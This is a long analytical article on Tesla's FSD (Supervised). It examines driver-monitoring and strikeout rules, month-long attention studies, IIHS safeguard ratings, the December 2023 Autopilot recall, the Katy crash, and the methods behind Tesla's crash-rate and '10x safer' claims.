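The warnings escalate if the driver ignores them, and eventually the system shuts off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspends FSD (Supervised) on that car for a week. Takeovers that the driver initiates do not count as strikeouts, which is sensible because counting them would discourage drivers from intervening.

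The suspension rule is lenient. Tesla forgives a strikeout after three and a half days if the driver gets no others in that time. Someone who ignored a full series of warnings every four days would collect about 90 strikeouts a year and never be suspended.

### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

Tesla used to ask more of drivers. In release notes from 2021, archived in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, it told them to "keep your hands on the wheel and remain attentive at all times". At that time, three forced shutdowns were enough for a suspension.

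In 2024 the camera became the main check on the driver. According to the release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, the car relied on the camera when the camera could see the driver's eyes and arms in sufficient light. Otherwise, including when the driver wore sunglasses, the car relied mainly on the wheel sensor. An earlier edition of Tesla's manual still required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but the current edition for newer cars requires them only to pay attention and "be ready to take over at all times". The manual for the 2012–2020 Model S still requires hands on the wheel, probably because those cars have no cabin camera.

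Tesla had good reason to rely less on steering-wheel checks and more on a camera. People can hold the wheel while reading a message, and a camera comes closer to measuring attention. But drivers can steer out of trouble faster when their hands are near the wheel, so the change gave up some protection against sudden mistakes.

Musk has since suggested that drivers may not need to keep their eyes on the road either. According to *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025), he told shareholders in November 2025 that "we almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive". He called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and expected to allow texting within a month or two, after a look at the safety statistics. When an X user asked on 4 December 2025 whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1, Musk replied, "Depending on context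 of surrounding traffic, yes."

Tesla's manual contradicts Musk, as it still tells drivers using FSD (Supervised) not to use handheld devices. Texting at the wheel is also illegal in nearly every US state. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), told Rogelberg that if drivers may text, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". This is a serious problem for Musk's plan because any statistics Tesla had by then came from drivers whom the car warned when they looked away, so they could not show how safe the system would be with drivers who were free to text.

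In April 2024, a Tesla using FSD hit a motorcyclist from behind in Snohomish County, near Seattle, and the motorcyclist died. According to CBS News, the Tesla's driver told the authorities that he had been looking at his phone.

### Tired and elderly drivers

Tesla also recommends the system to drivers who may struggle to supervise it. With software update 2025.32.3, some cars reportedly began to show the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, objected to this in a letter to the US transport secretary. He was less concerned about offering help to an alert driver who briefly drifts out of the lane (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026). A drowsy driver may be less able to supervise the system as it requires.

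A possible defence of the message is that a drowsy person driving without the software is also dangerous, and software that keeps the car in its lane might prevent a crash in the next few minutes. But the software also takes over the steering and braking that may be keeping the driver awake. Advising the driver to stop and rest would avoid both problems.

The older drivers who most need FSD may be least able to supervise it, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. The article quotes Musk as saying that the system "enables safer mobility" for seniors. Tesla has advertised it with a 93-year-old driver who, according to the company's small print, must watch the road. FSD could help someone with stiff joints but good eyesight. It is a worse match for someone who reacts slowly or has trouble following several vehicles at once, because a supervisor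 has to track traffic and react quickly.

Some people stop supervising altogether. The NBC News investigation that Krishnamoorthi was responding to found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that NBC found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

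Forty-three videos from a fleet of millions cannot show how common this is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring can fail in the case that should be easiest to detect. Some drivers told NBC they had evaded the camera. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitoring when something obstructs the camera or the driver's eyes, and what findings would lead the agency to call it a defect.

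### What happens to attention over a month

The best evidence from real roads comes from studies in which IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars and filmed them driving for about a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of these studies.

In one study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for a month with Pilot Assist, a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The researchers divided them into three groups according to the version of the car's software they used. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Two of the groups were also more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, whose software had updated attention reminders,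 did not become more distracted over time, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not tell whether the software explained the difference, partly because they had recruited that group from people who drove a lot on motorways.

An earlier Volvo study, summarised in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found a larger change. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

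The other 2024 study is more relevant to Tesla. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because Autopilot relied only on the wheel sensor at the time.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalation to stronger warnings fell by 64%. IIHS attributes this to drivers learning the timing of the reminders. Drivers nudged the wheel soon enough to stop the alarm and, in some cases, went back to what they were doing. In the seconds around each alert, they looked away and had both hands off the wheel more often than at the start of the month.

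A 64% fall in escalations would look like a success in Tesla's logs. Mueller, who led the study, saw something encouraging in it because it shows that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do. Tesla would need to make the desired response harder to fake. Its cabin camera is a step in that direction because it can detect a driver looking down even if they nudge the wheel. Nobody has published a comparable month-long study of drivers using FSD (Supervised) with the current monitoring, so it is unclear how much the camera has helped.

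### What experienced users say

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews from March to July 2024 with 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months. Fifteen of them used it for 90% or more of their driving. Their accounts describe FSD and how drivers compensate for its weaknesses.

Several participants described lapses in attention. One fell asleep on a motorway and "almost missed a few seconds". Another said that on long drives "you could zone out", to the point of not remembering that you were driving. A third felt nervous when returning to manual control, which suggests that some users may lose confidence in the driving skills they need in an emergency.

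Supervising was also a different task from driving. One user had to watch both the traffic and how the car was interpreting it, and described the result as "almost 2 sets of drivers". Another had been through certain junctions about a hundred times. The car drove the same way 98 times and then, "out of the blue", did something different. This pattern is difficult to supervise because drivers relax after so many uneventful passes, and the next exception comes without warning.

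But many participants had adapted well. They learned where the car tended to perform poorly and watched more closely there. After a few takeovers, one found that intervening "wasn't as scary anymore". Another sometimes turned the system off "just to stay sharp". Some used it mainly on motorways and avoided busy city streets, setting themselves a domain limit that Tesla does not impose.

This supports Tesla's argument that drivers can judge where the system works. But Mukherjee and colleagues recruited through social media and personal contacts, and many participants belonged to online communities that discuss FSD, so they had probably learned more about its faults than a person who tries it for a month. Participants said they had received little formal instruction, and several learned from YouTube or other owners. Software updates also forced them to relearn what they could trust. Popa notes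 that drivers in the Netherlands must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on.

### Why taking over is hard

Laboratory research helps explain these lapses. When people steer, they look where they want to go and their hands follow. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, describes how automatic steering breaks this link. The study cites an earlier experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swerved further sideways and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

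*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, published in 2025, cites clear evidence that people using hands-off Level 2 systems look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at places where danger may appear. A camera that checks whether a driver is facing forward could miss this, because someone can look through the windscreen without checking the side street where a cyclist is about to emerge.

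Trust probably adds to the problem. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people come to trust a system more when it only occasionally needs their help. It also stresses that monitoring is especially important in towns, where drivers have to anticipate complicated situations.

Researchers have often measured how quickly drivers can take over, but their figures do not transfer easily to FSD. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review from 2026, defines takeover time as the interval between a request to take over and the start of manual driving. That definition suits a Level 3 system, which must make such a request. When FSD misreads a red light, it may make no request, and the driver has to notice the mistake before reacting. However, an FSD driver who is supervising properly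 is already watching the road, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading.

Test drivers may also react unusually quickly. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports 2025 tests in real cars with young, experienced and highly attentive participants. The researchers advise treating the results as relatively short reference values. In the Autopilot study by IIHS and MIT, drivers took about three seconds on average just to respond to a visual reminder, usually by nudging the wheel.

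### A two-second glance at a red light

Small delays matter because a car that accelerates from a standstill covers more ground with every second. The distance is

d = ½ × a × t²

where a is the acceleration and t is the time. If the time doubles, the distance quadruples.

In the earlier example, the car wrongly pulls away from a red light at 2 metres per second squared, with the nearest crossing lane 5 metres ahead. A driver who is watching and reacts after 1.5 seconds lets it roll about 2 metres and can still stop it before the crossing lane. A driver who looks at a phone for the first 2 seconds and then takes the same 1.5 seconds to react lets it roll about 12 metres. The car is then moving at nearly 16 mph and needs another 3.5 metres to stop, even with hard braking.

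In this example, a driver can look away for only about half a second after the car starts moving and still keep it out of the crossing traffic.

Attention warnings take much longer. IIHS asks that a system begin a combined visual and audible alert within 10 seconds of the driver looking away. Tesla does not state in its manual how long a driver can look away before the first warning. Even a warning after 4 seconds would come too late at this red light. Warnings can shorten long lapses and encourage better habits, but they cannot help a driver who glances down just as the car makes a sudden mistake.

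### How Tesla's safeguards compared with others

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests of how well 14 partial automation systems keep drivers involved. IIHS engineers covered the monitoring camera, obscured the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone. They timed the alerts and checked what the car did if the driver never responded.

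Eleven of the 14 systems, including both of Tesla's, received an overall rating of "poor". Only Lexus's Teammate reached "acceptable". The table shows some of the ratings published by IIHS.

| Safeguard | FSD (Beta) | Autopilot | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise | Lexus Teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | Marginal |
| Attention reminders | Acceptable | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
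| Emergency procedures | Acceptable | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| Driver involved in lane changes | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Shared steering | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Overall | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable |

These ratings are limited evidence about the current FSD, because IIHS tested software version 2023.7.10, which predates both the December 2023 recall and Tesla's move to camera-first monitoring. Some criteria also conflict with the product's purpose. For a good rating, the driver must initiate or confirm every lane change, but Tesla sells FSD as a system that chooses lanes itself. The weak score for driver monitoring is more important, because the more decisions a system makes for the driver, the more it matters to check that the driver is watching them.

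The score for shared steering suggests a change Tesla could make without making the car less capable. In both Tesla systems, lane centring switched off when the driver did any manual steering, while other systems allow a small correction and then resume. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which people whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but switching off lane centring whenever drivers steer does give them a reason not to touch the wheel.

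### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which the system had allegedly been on. Investigators set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or the other driver being at fault. They counted 75 crashes with FSD Beta separately, so the findings mainly concern Autopilot, the older system.

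According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 crashes followed three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car ran off the road. Cruise control could stay on, so the car could keep going with nobody steering.

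NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

In one of these crashes, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit and injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

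Crash files show that many drivers who were not supervising still met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time, so Tesla's checks failed to identify them. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. Crash files leave out every mistake that a driver corrected, so they cannot be used to measure how often drivers supervise well.

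Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update added more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, it also added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. The update therefore required more attention from drivers on harder roads but did not block Autopilot there.

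By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Whether it works is less clear. NHTSA opened a review of the remedy on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed its investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

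The agency's own tests also cast doubt on the recall. When its engineers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash and NHTSA did not compare the crash rates before and after the update. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion or closed the review.

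### Katy and the risk of blaming too early

In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that he had switched on the self-driving software. From that account alone, it was easy to assume that the software had lost control of the car.

Almost four weeks later, the NTSB published the data showing that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. His statement was true, but it left out this, the most important fact. The crash happened in daylight and clear weather on a dry road, so poor visibility does not explain it either.

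Some of the coverage then made the opposite error, overstating what was known about the driver's role. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, said that a human had been steering. The NTSB had described only what the driver did with the accelerator. It did not say who or what was steering, or why he pressed the pedal. One possibility is that he mistook it for the brake.

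Investigators also have to consider how the car and driver share control. Tesla tells drivers in its manual that they may press the accelerator lightly to help the system past a stop sign or traffic light, and two of the users Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed did this. It is therefore normal for a driver to press the accelerator with the system on, but full acceleration towards the end of a residential street is unusual, and investigators could reasonably ask whether the car should have responded differently. The driver could still bear most or all of the responsibility.

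Condon reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology, including the Katy crash. A simple count of crashes with FSD (Supervised) engaged would probably include it, whatever cause the NTSB finds.

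## What the crash figures show and what they leave out

Tesla reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) travel about 5.3 million miles for each major collision, while the average US driver travels about 660,000, according to Electrek. Most of this eightfold gap comes from Tesla's choice of comparison group and what it counts as a collision. Teslas driven manually on the same types of road have about twice as many major collisions per mile as those using FSD (Supervised). Even this smaller difference does not prove that the system prevents crashes, because drivers choose when to switch it on.

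### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla's cars detect collisions with their own sensors and send the data to the company. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online file of evidence for European regulators, defines a collision as "major" if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tightener. A "minor" collision sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it. The count includes collisions regardless of fault, including those where another driver ran into the Tesla.

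Many collisions with pedestrians probably fall outside both categories. If a 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 40 mph, the impact slows the car by only about 2.6 km/h, so the airbags may not go off even if the person dies. Tesla appears to know about this gap, since it writes in explaining its method that US records of fatal crashes include some "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types".

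Some very severe crashes may also be missing. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it received no data because the car was too badly damaged.

Tesla compares FSD with three groups. The table combines the FSD and US figures with the figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

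| Group | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | 660,000 | 8 times |

Tesla estimated the US average itself by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Government data don't separate motorways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so Tesla applied the split from its own manually driven cars to the whole country. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid", but its executives usually quote the comparison with the average driver.

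### The claim of "10 times safer"

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". The chair of Tesla's board repeated the claim that November. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if airbags went off, but counted all tow-away crashes for the rest of the country. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to set off an airbag.

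For Reuters, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former NHTSA statistician, counted only crashes in which airbags deployed on both sides of Tesla's comparison. This reduced the safety advantage Tesla had calculated from ten times to about three. Tesla could have done the same calculation, because the federal data it used also record airbag deployments. Its original figure also included driving on Autopilot, which people use mainly on motorways.

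In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD, but it kept the tow-away baseline. The first report listed 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and Tesla claimed a sevenfold advantage. Tesla has since raised the claim to ninefold. If Benedetti's correction also fits the 2026 baseline, the average US vehicle travels roughly 2 million miles per airbag crash, about as far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety. FSD's advantage over the average driver would then be about two and a half times.

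Tesla has a reasonable argument for using tow-away crashes, since another federal database consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property. Tesla also notes that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, which would make the US average look safer than it is. But neither point justifies using a different threshold for each side of the comparison.

Tesla also says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. According to Carrier Management, this estimate assumes that Teslas using FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each one is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

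On 16 June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They asked whether the agency had ever evaluated the claims that FSD was seven or ten times safer, or requested the data behind them. They also asked about the five-second rule, crashes missing from Tesla's automatic reports, and the redactions in its reports to NHTSA. They wanted answers by 6 July, but no reply appears to be public. When Reuters put its findings to NHTSA in May, the agency referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment.

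### How road type creates a difference

Motorways have no traffic lights or crossing traffic, so people crash less often per mile there than in cities. If people use a system mostly on motorways, it will have a low crash rate even if it doesn't make driving safer.

Suppose that everyone, with or without the system, crashes once per 4 million motorway miles and once per million city miles. If 80% of the miles with the system are on motorways, its rate is

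0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.4 crashes per million miles,

or one crash per 2.5 million miles. If people without the system drive only 30% of their miles on motorways, their rate is

0.3 ÷ 4 + 0.7 ÷ 1 = 0.775 crashes per million miles,

or one per 1.3 million miles. The system looks nearly twice as safe, although it makes no difference on any road.

Tesla's European file is detailed enough to remove this effect from the company's figures. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures are for cars with HW4, and the manual figures are for Teslas with active safety.

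| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million FSD miles | Major collisions per million manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main through road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busier town street | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Residential or service road | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

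Overall, manual drivers had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD users. If manual drivers had covered the same distance on the same mix of roads as FSD users, they would have had about 753 major collisions at their rates for each road type. FSD users had 382, so accounting for road type reduces the ratio to about two, and most of the difference remains.

This advantage is recent in towns. In the same months of 2024, FSD users had 0.67 major collisions per million miles on busier town streets, compared with 0.78 for manual drivers. On residential roads the rates were almost equal, at 1.04 for FSD users and 1.02 for manual drivers. The FSD rates are imprecise because they are based on only 67 collisions, but they gave little support for the claim that the system was several times safer in towns.

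By 2025 FSD's crash rate on busier town streets had fallen by 43%, too much for chance to explain. Tesla credits its software updates, and the timing fits, because version 13 came out at the end of 2024. But FSD mileage also grew about 4.5-fold between the two years, so the drivers and their habits may have changed too.

### Newer cars, different drivers and easier miles

HW4 cars date from 2023 or later, while the manual group apparently includes every Tesla with active safety, some of them about ten years old. A fairer test would compare HW4 cars with the system on and off. The age gap is much wider in the comparison with the average US vehicle, which is 12.8 years old, while the average Tesla is 4.1. Most makers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring over that period, so almost any new car would do well against that average.

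The drivers may also differ. Koopman points out that owners who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers or live in wealthier areas with better roads. In Tesla's November 2025 report, its oldest cars, which lack active safety features, travelled 776,000 miles per major collision away from motorways, compared with Tesla's estimate of 505,000 for the average US vehicle. Koopman suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better, their roads may be safer, or Tesla may be missing crashes. The tow-away baseline could also explain the gap.

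Even the same driver in the same car does not use FSD at random. Many people switch it off in heavy traffic or bad weather. Suppose the hardest 5% of miles produce crashes at ten times the rate of the rest. If the driver takes over for those miles, the system's crash rate will be 31% below the average for all miles, even if it drives only as well as the person does. Those miles also count as manual driving, which raises the crash rate that FSD is compared with.

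Tesla acknowledges this problem in its European file. It cannot adjust its fleet figures for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as "observational associations", not proof of cause and effect. A randomised trial would provide much stronger evidence. Tesla could offer FSD free to randomly chosen owners and compare all crashes in their cars, whether the system was on or off, with those of owners who did not get the offer.

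### Takeovers just before trouble

Under the five-second rule, Tesla counts a crash as manual if the driver sees the car heading into fog, takes over and crashes eight seconds later. At 70 mph, a car covers only about 156 metres in five seconds. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window, and its July 2026 letter about reduced visibility used 15 seconds.

A longer period is not always better, because it also counts some crashes that the driver caused after taking over from FSD. If the car pulls away from a red light into crossing traffic, the crash will usually happen within five seconds, so Tesla's rule includes it. The rule is more likely to miss crashes after a slow or confused handover. Tesla could publish its collision counts for 5, 15 and 30 seconds. If the counts were nearly the same, this criticism would be much weaker.

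Successful takeovers affect the figures much more. When a driver brakes in time, the collision count does not include the system's mistake. That is fair if the aim is to measure how safe the car and its driver are together, which is how Tesla presents the figures to European regulators. But it means Tesla is comparing people who drive with FSD to people who drive without it, so the figures cannot show how safe the software would be without a driver.

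Tesla measures how often drivers take over but does not publish the figures. One former employee told Reuters that screens in a Tesla office in Utah showed the miles between interventions, and that the number "would go up and down like the stock market". Tesla also has not published the starting rate for its claimed 25-fold improvement in version 15.

### Near misses

Tesla's European file also reports how often automatic emergency braking activates. The brakes activate this way only when the car detects an imminent crash, so activations are a useful measure of near misses, and they far outnumber collisions. In North America, cars using FSD had 73% to 84% fewer activations per mile than manually driven Teslas, depending on the type of road.

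However, FSD and the emergency brakes rely on the same cameras. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, FSD may not stop and the emergency brakes may not activate, so the dangerous moment would not appear in the data.

The European tests are informative because Tesla trains its staff there to intervene as little as possible. On most types of road, emergency braking activated 70% to 97% less often than when customers drove manually. On residential and service roads, though, Tesla's staff had 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, or 683 per million miles, compared with 654 for customers. The true rate could be much higher or lower because the staff drove so few miles, but the figures show no advantage over manual driving on these roads.

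### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Most collisions kill nobody, so a low collision rate does not establish a low death rate. Deaths are rare enough that a dangerous system could go a long way without one by luck. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance drops to 5% when r × n is about 3, so after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

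r = 3 ÷ n.

The US rate was 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles in a 2024 InsideEVs article, and has since fallen to between about 1.1 and 1.2. To show that it is no deadlier than average driving, a system would have to cover 250 million miles without a death if the average rate is 1.2, or about 273 million if it is 1.1. To show that it is at most half as deadly as the 1.2 average, it would need 500 million miles without a death. A single death raises the upper bound on the system's death rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of miles driven, which increases the 250 million miles required to about 395 million.

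The same rule applies to other rare events. Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision caused by FSD's performance. The rule gives an upper bound on the collision rate of one per 264,000 miles. Tesla's customers in North America had one major or minor collision per 490,000 miles when driving manually, which is below that bound, so Tesla's test was too short to show that FSD does better.

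European customers have since driven much further. EVwire reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving, and says that Reuters verified the counts. FSD's collision rate was about a quarter of the manual rate. Because there were only 12 FSD collisions, the true manual rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8 times the FSD rate, before allowing for differences in roads and drivers. In July, with 65 million kilometres, the manual rate was 5.2 times the FSD rate.

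Tesla's cars have driven more than enough miles with FSD in North America to estimate a death rate. HW4 cars covered 704 million miles with FSD in the third quarter of 2025 alone. They covered 1.9 billion in the first ten months of that year, a distance over which about 23 deaths would be expected at the national rate. But Tesla does not publish the number of deaths. According to Koopman, Tesla's explanation is that the cars' automatic reports do not record whether anyone died. He considers this a poor excuse because Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA.

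A death rate for each type of road would still be hard to calculate. On residential and service roads, FSD covered only about 30 million miles in that quarter. At that pace it would take two years to reach 250 million, and Tesla would have replaced the software several times by then. To judge the system on these roads, investigators also need to know what happened in individual crashes.

### What companies have to report

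The main public record of those crashes comes from the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital,
- involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or
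- set off an airbag in any of the vehicles.

The company must file the report within five days of learning of the crash. The order covers collisions with pedestrians that may be missing from Tesla's own statistics.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA dropped this criterion for Level 2 but kept it for more highly automated systems. This change alone should reduce the number of reports, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. The order runs until April 2028.

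NHTSA uses the reports to look for possible defects. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that they are a poor basis for comparing companies. Companies do not have to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have driven, so the reports alone cannot give a crash rate. A company whose cars send data automatically, as Tesla's do, will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

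The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage, fleet size and type of road. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. The agency could use these figures to calculate Tesla's crash rates, but it would have to publish the mileage before anyone else could check the rates.

### What Tesla redacts

NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its domain, and the written account. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) analyzed the federal data and found that Tesla redacts all three in virtually every report, including 99.9% of the written accounts. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. The senators overstated the problem when they asked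 why Tesla may redact "all details", since the city, month, road type and speed before the crash remain public.

Without the version, outsiders generally cannot tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD. "Verified Engaged" in a report means only that Tesla's data confirm that one of its driver assistance systems was on. The domain field would help show where Tesla thinks FSD should operate. For a crash on a foggy rural road, for example, it would show whether Tesla considered those conditions suitable for the system.

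Tesla says the redacted information is confidential business information. In 2025, after *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the data, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. That is a legitimate concern for the version numbers, because a rival could follow Tesla's progress from one release to the next. The argument is less convincing for the written accounts, since Tesla's competitors publish theirs. Rivals would learn little from a separate field containing only "FSD" or "Autopilot", and adding it would remove one of the biggest obstacles to using the reports.

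A request for confidentiality does not guarantee it. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the information qualifies, but NHTSA withholds it until then.

### What the crash counts can show

Lambert counts nearly 4,000 of these reports filed by Tesla, about 85% of the total for all companies. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's cars probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's. That mileage and the cars' automatic reporting could together explain much of Tesla's share.

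Monthly crashes rose from 135 in March 2026 to 207 in May, 209 in June and 236 in July, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). These are Electrek's own totals from NHTSA's files. Anyone repeating the count has to remove duplicates, because companies update their reports and two companies can report the same crash. NHTSA's data release up to 15 May could be used to check the March figure, but not those for June and July.

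*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, also used NHTSA's data. It counted 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, about 106 a month. The number had risen in a year by 160% on motorways and 186% on other roads. The count is compatible with Electrek's higher totals, which also include crashes without airbag deployments.

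These figures do not fully support Motorhead's headline, because they do not compare FSD with human drivers or separate it from Autopilot. Motorhead also reports that the share of FSD miles driven away from motorways rose from 36% to 42%. At the 2025 collision rates, this shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate by about 7%, making Tesla look worse without any change in safety.

Motorhead's percentages imply that about 350 airbag crashes were reported to NHTSA in the first nine months of 2025. In its European file, Tesla counts 382 major collisions in the first ten months for FSD on HW4 cars alone. The NHTSA total should be much higher than Tesla's, because it also covers Autopilot and older cars and uses the 30-second rule. The discrepancy may be because Tesla's figure includes Canada and Mexico, as well as collisions in which only a seat-belt tightener went off. But some crashes may also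 be missing from the federal data, given Tesla's trouble identifying crashes with FSD on.

Electrek has recovered some of the missing detail by matching the place, time and vehicle in redacted reports with local news about fatal crashes. It found that four crashes in July had killed seven people, and that the public had not been told driver assistance was on. In one, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, the Tesla was turning left across the path of a motorcycle. This suggests FSD was on, since Autopilot does not turn at junctions, but the redactions prevent anyone from confirming it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

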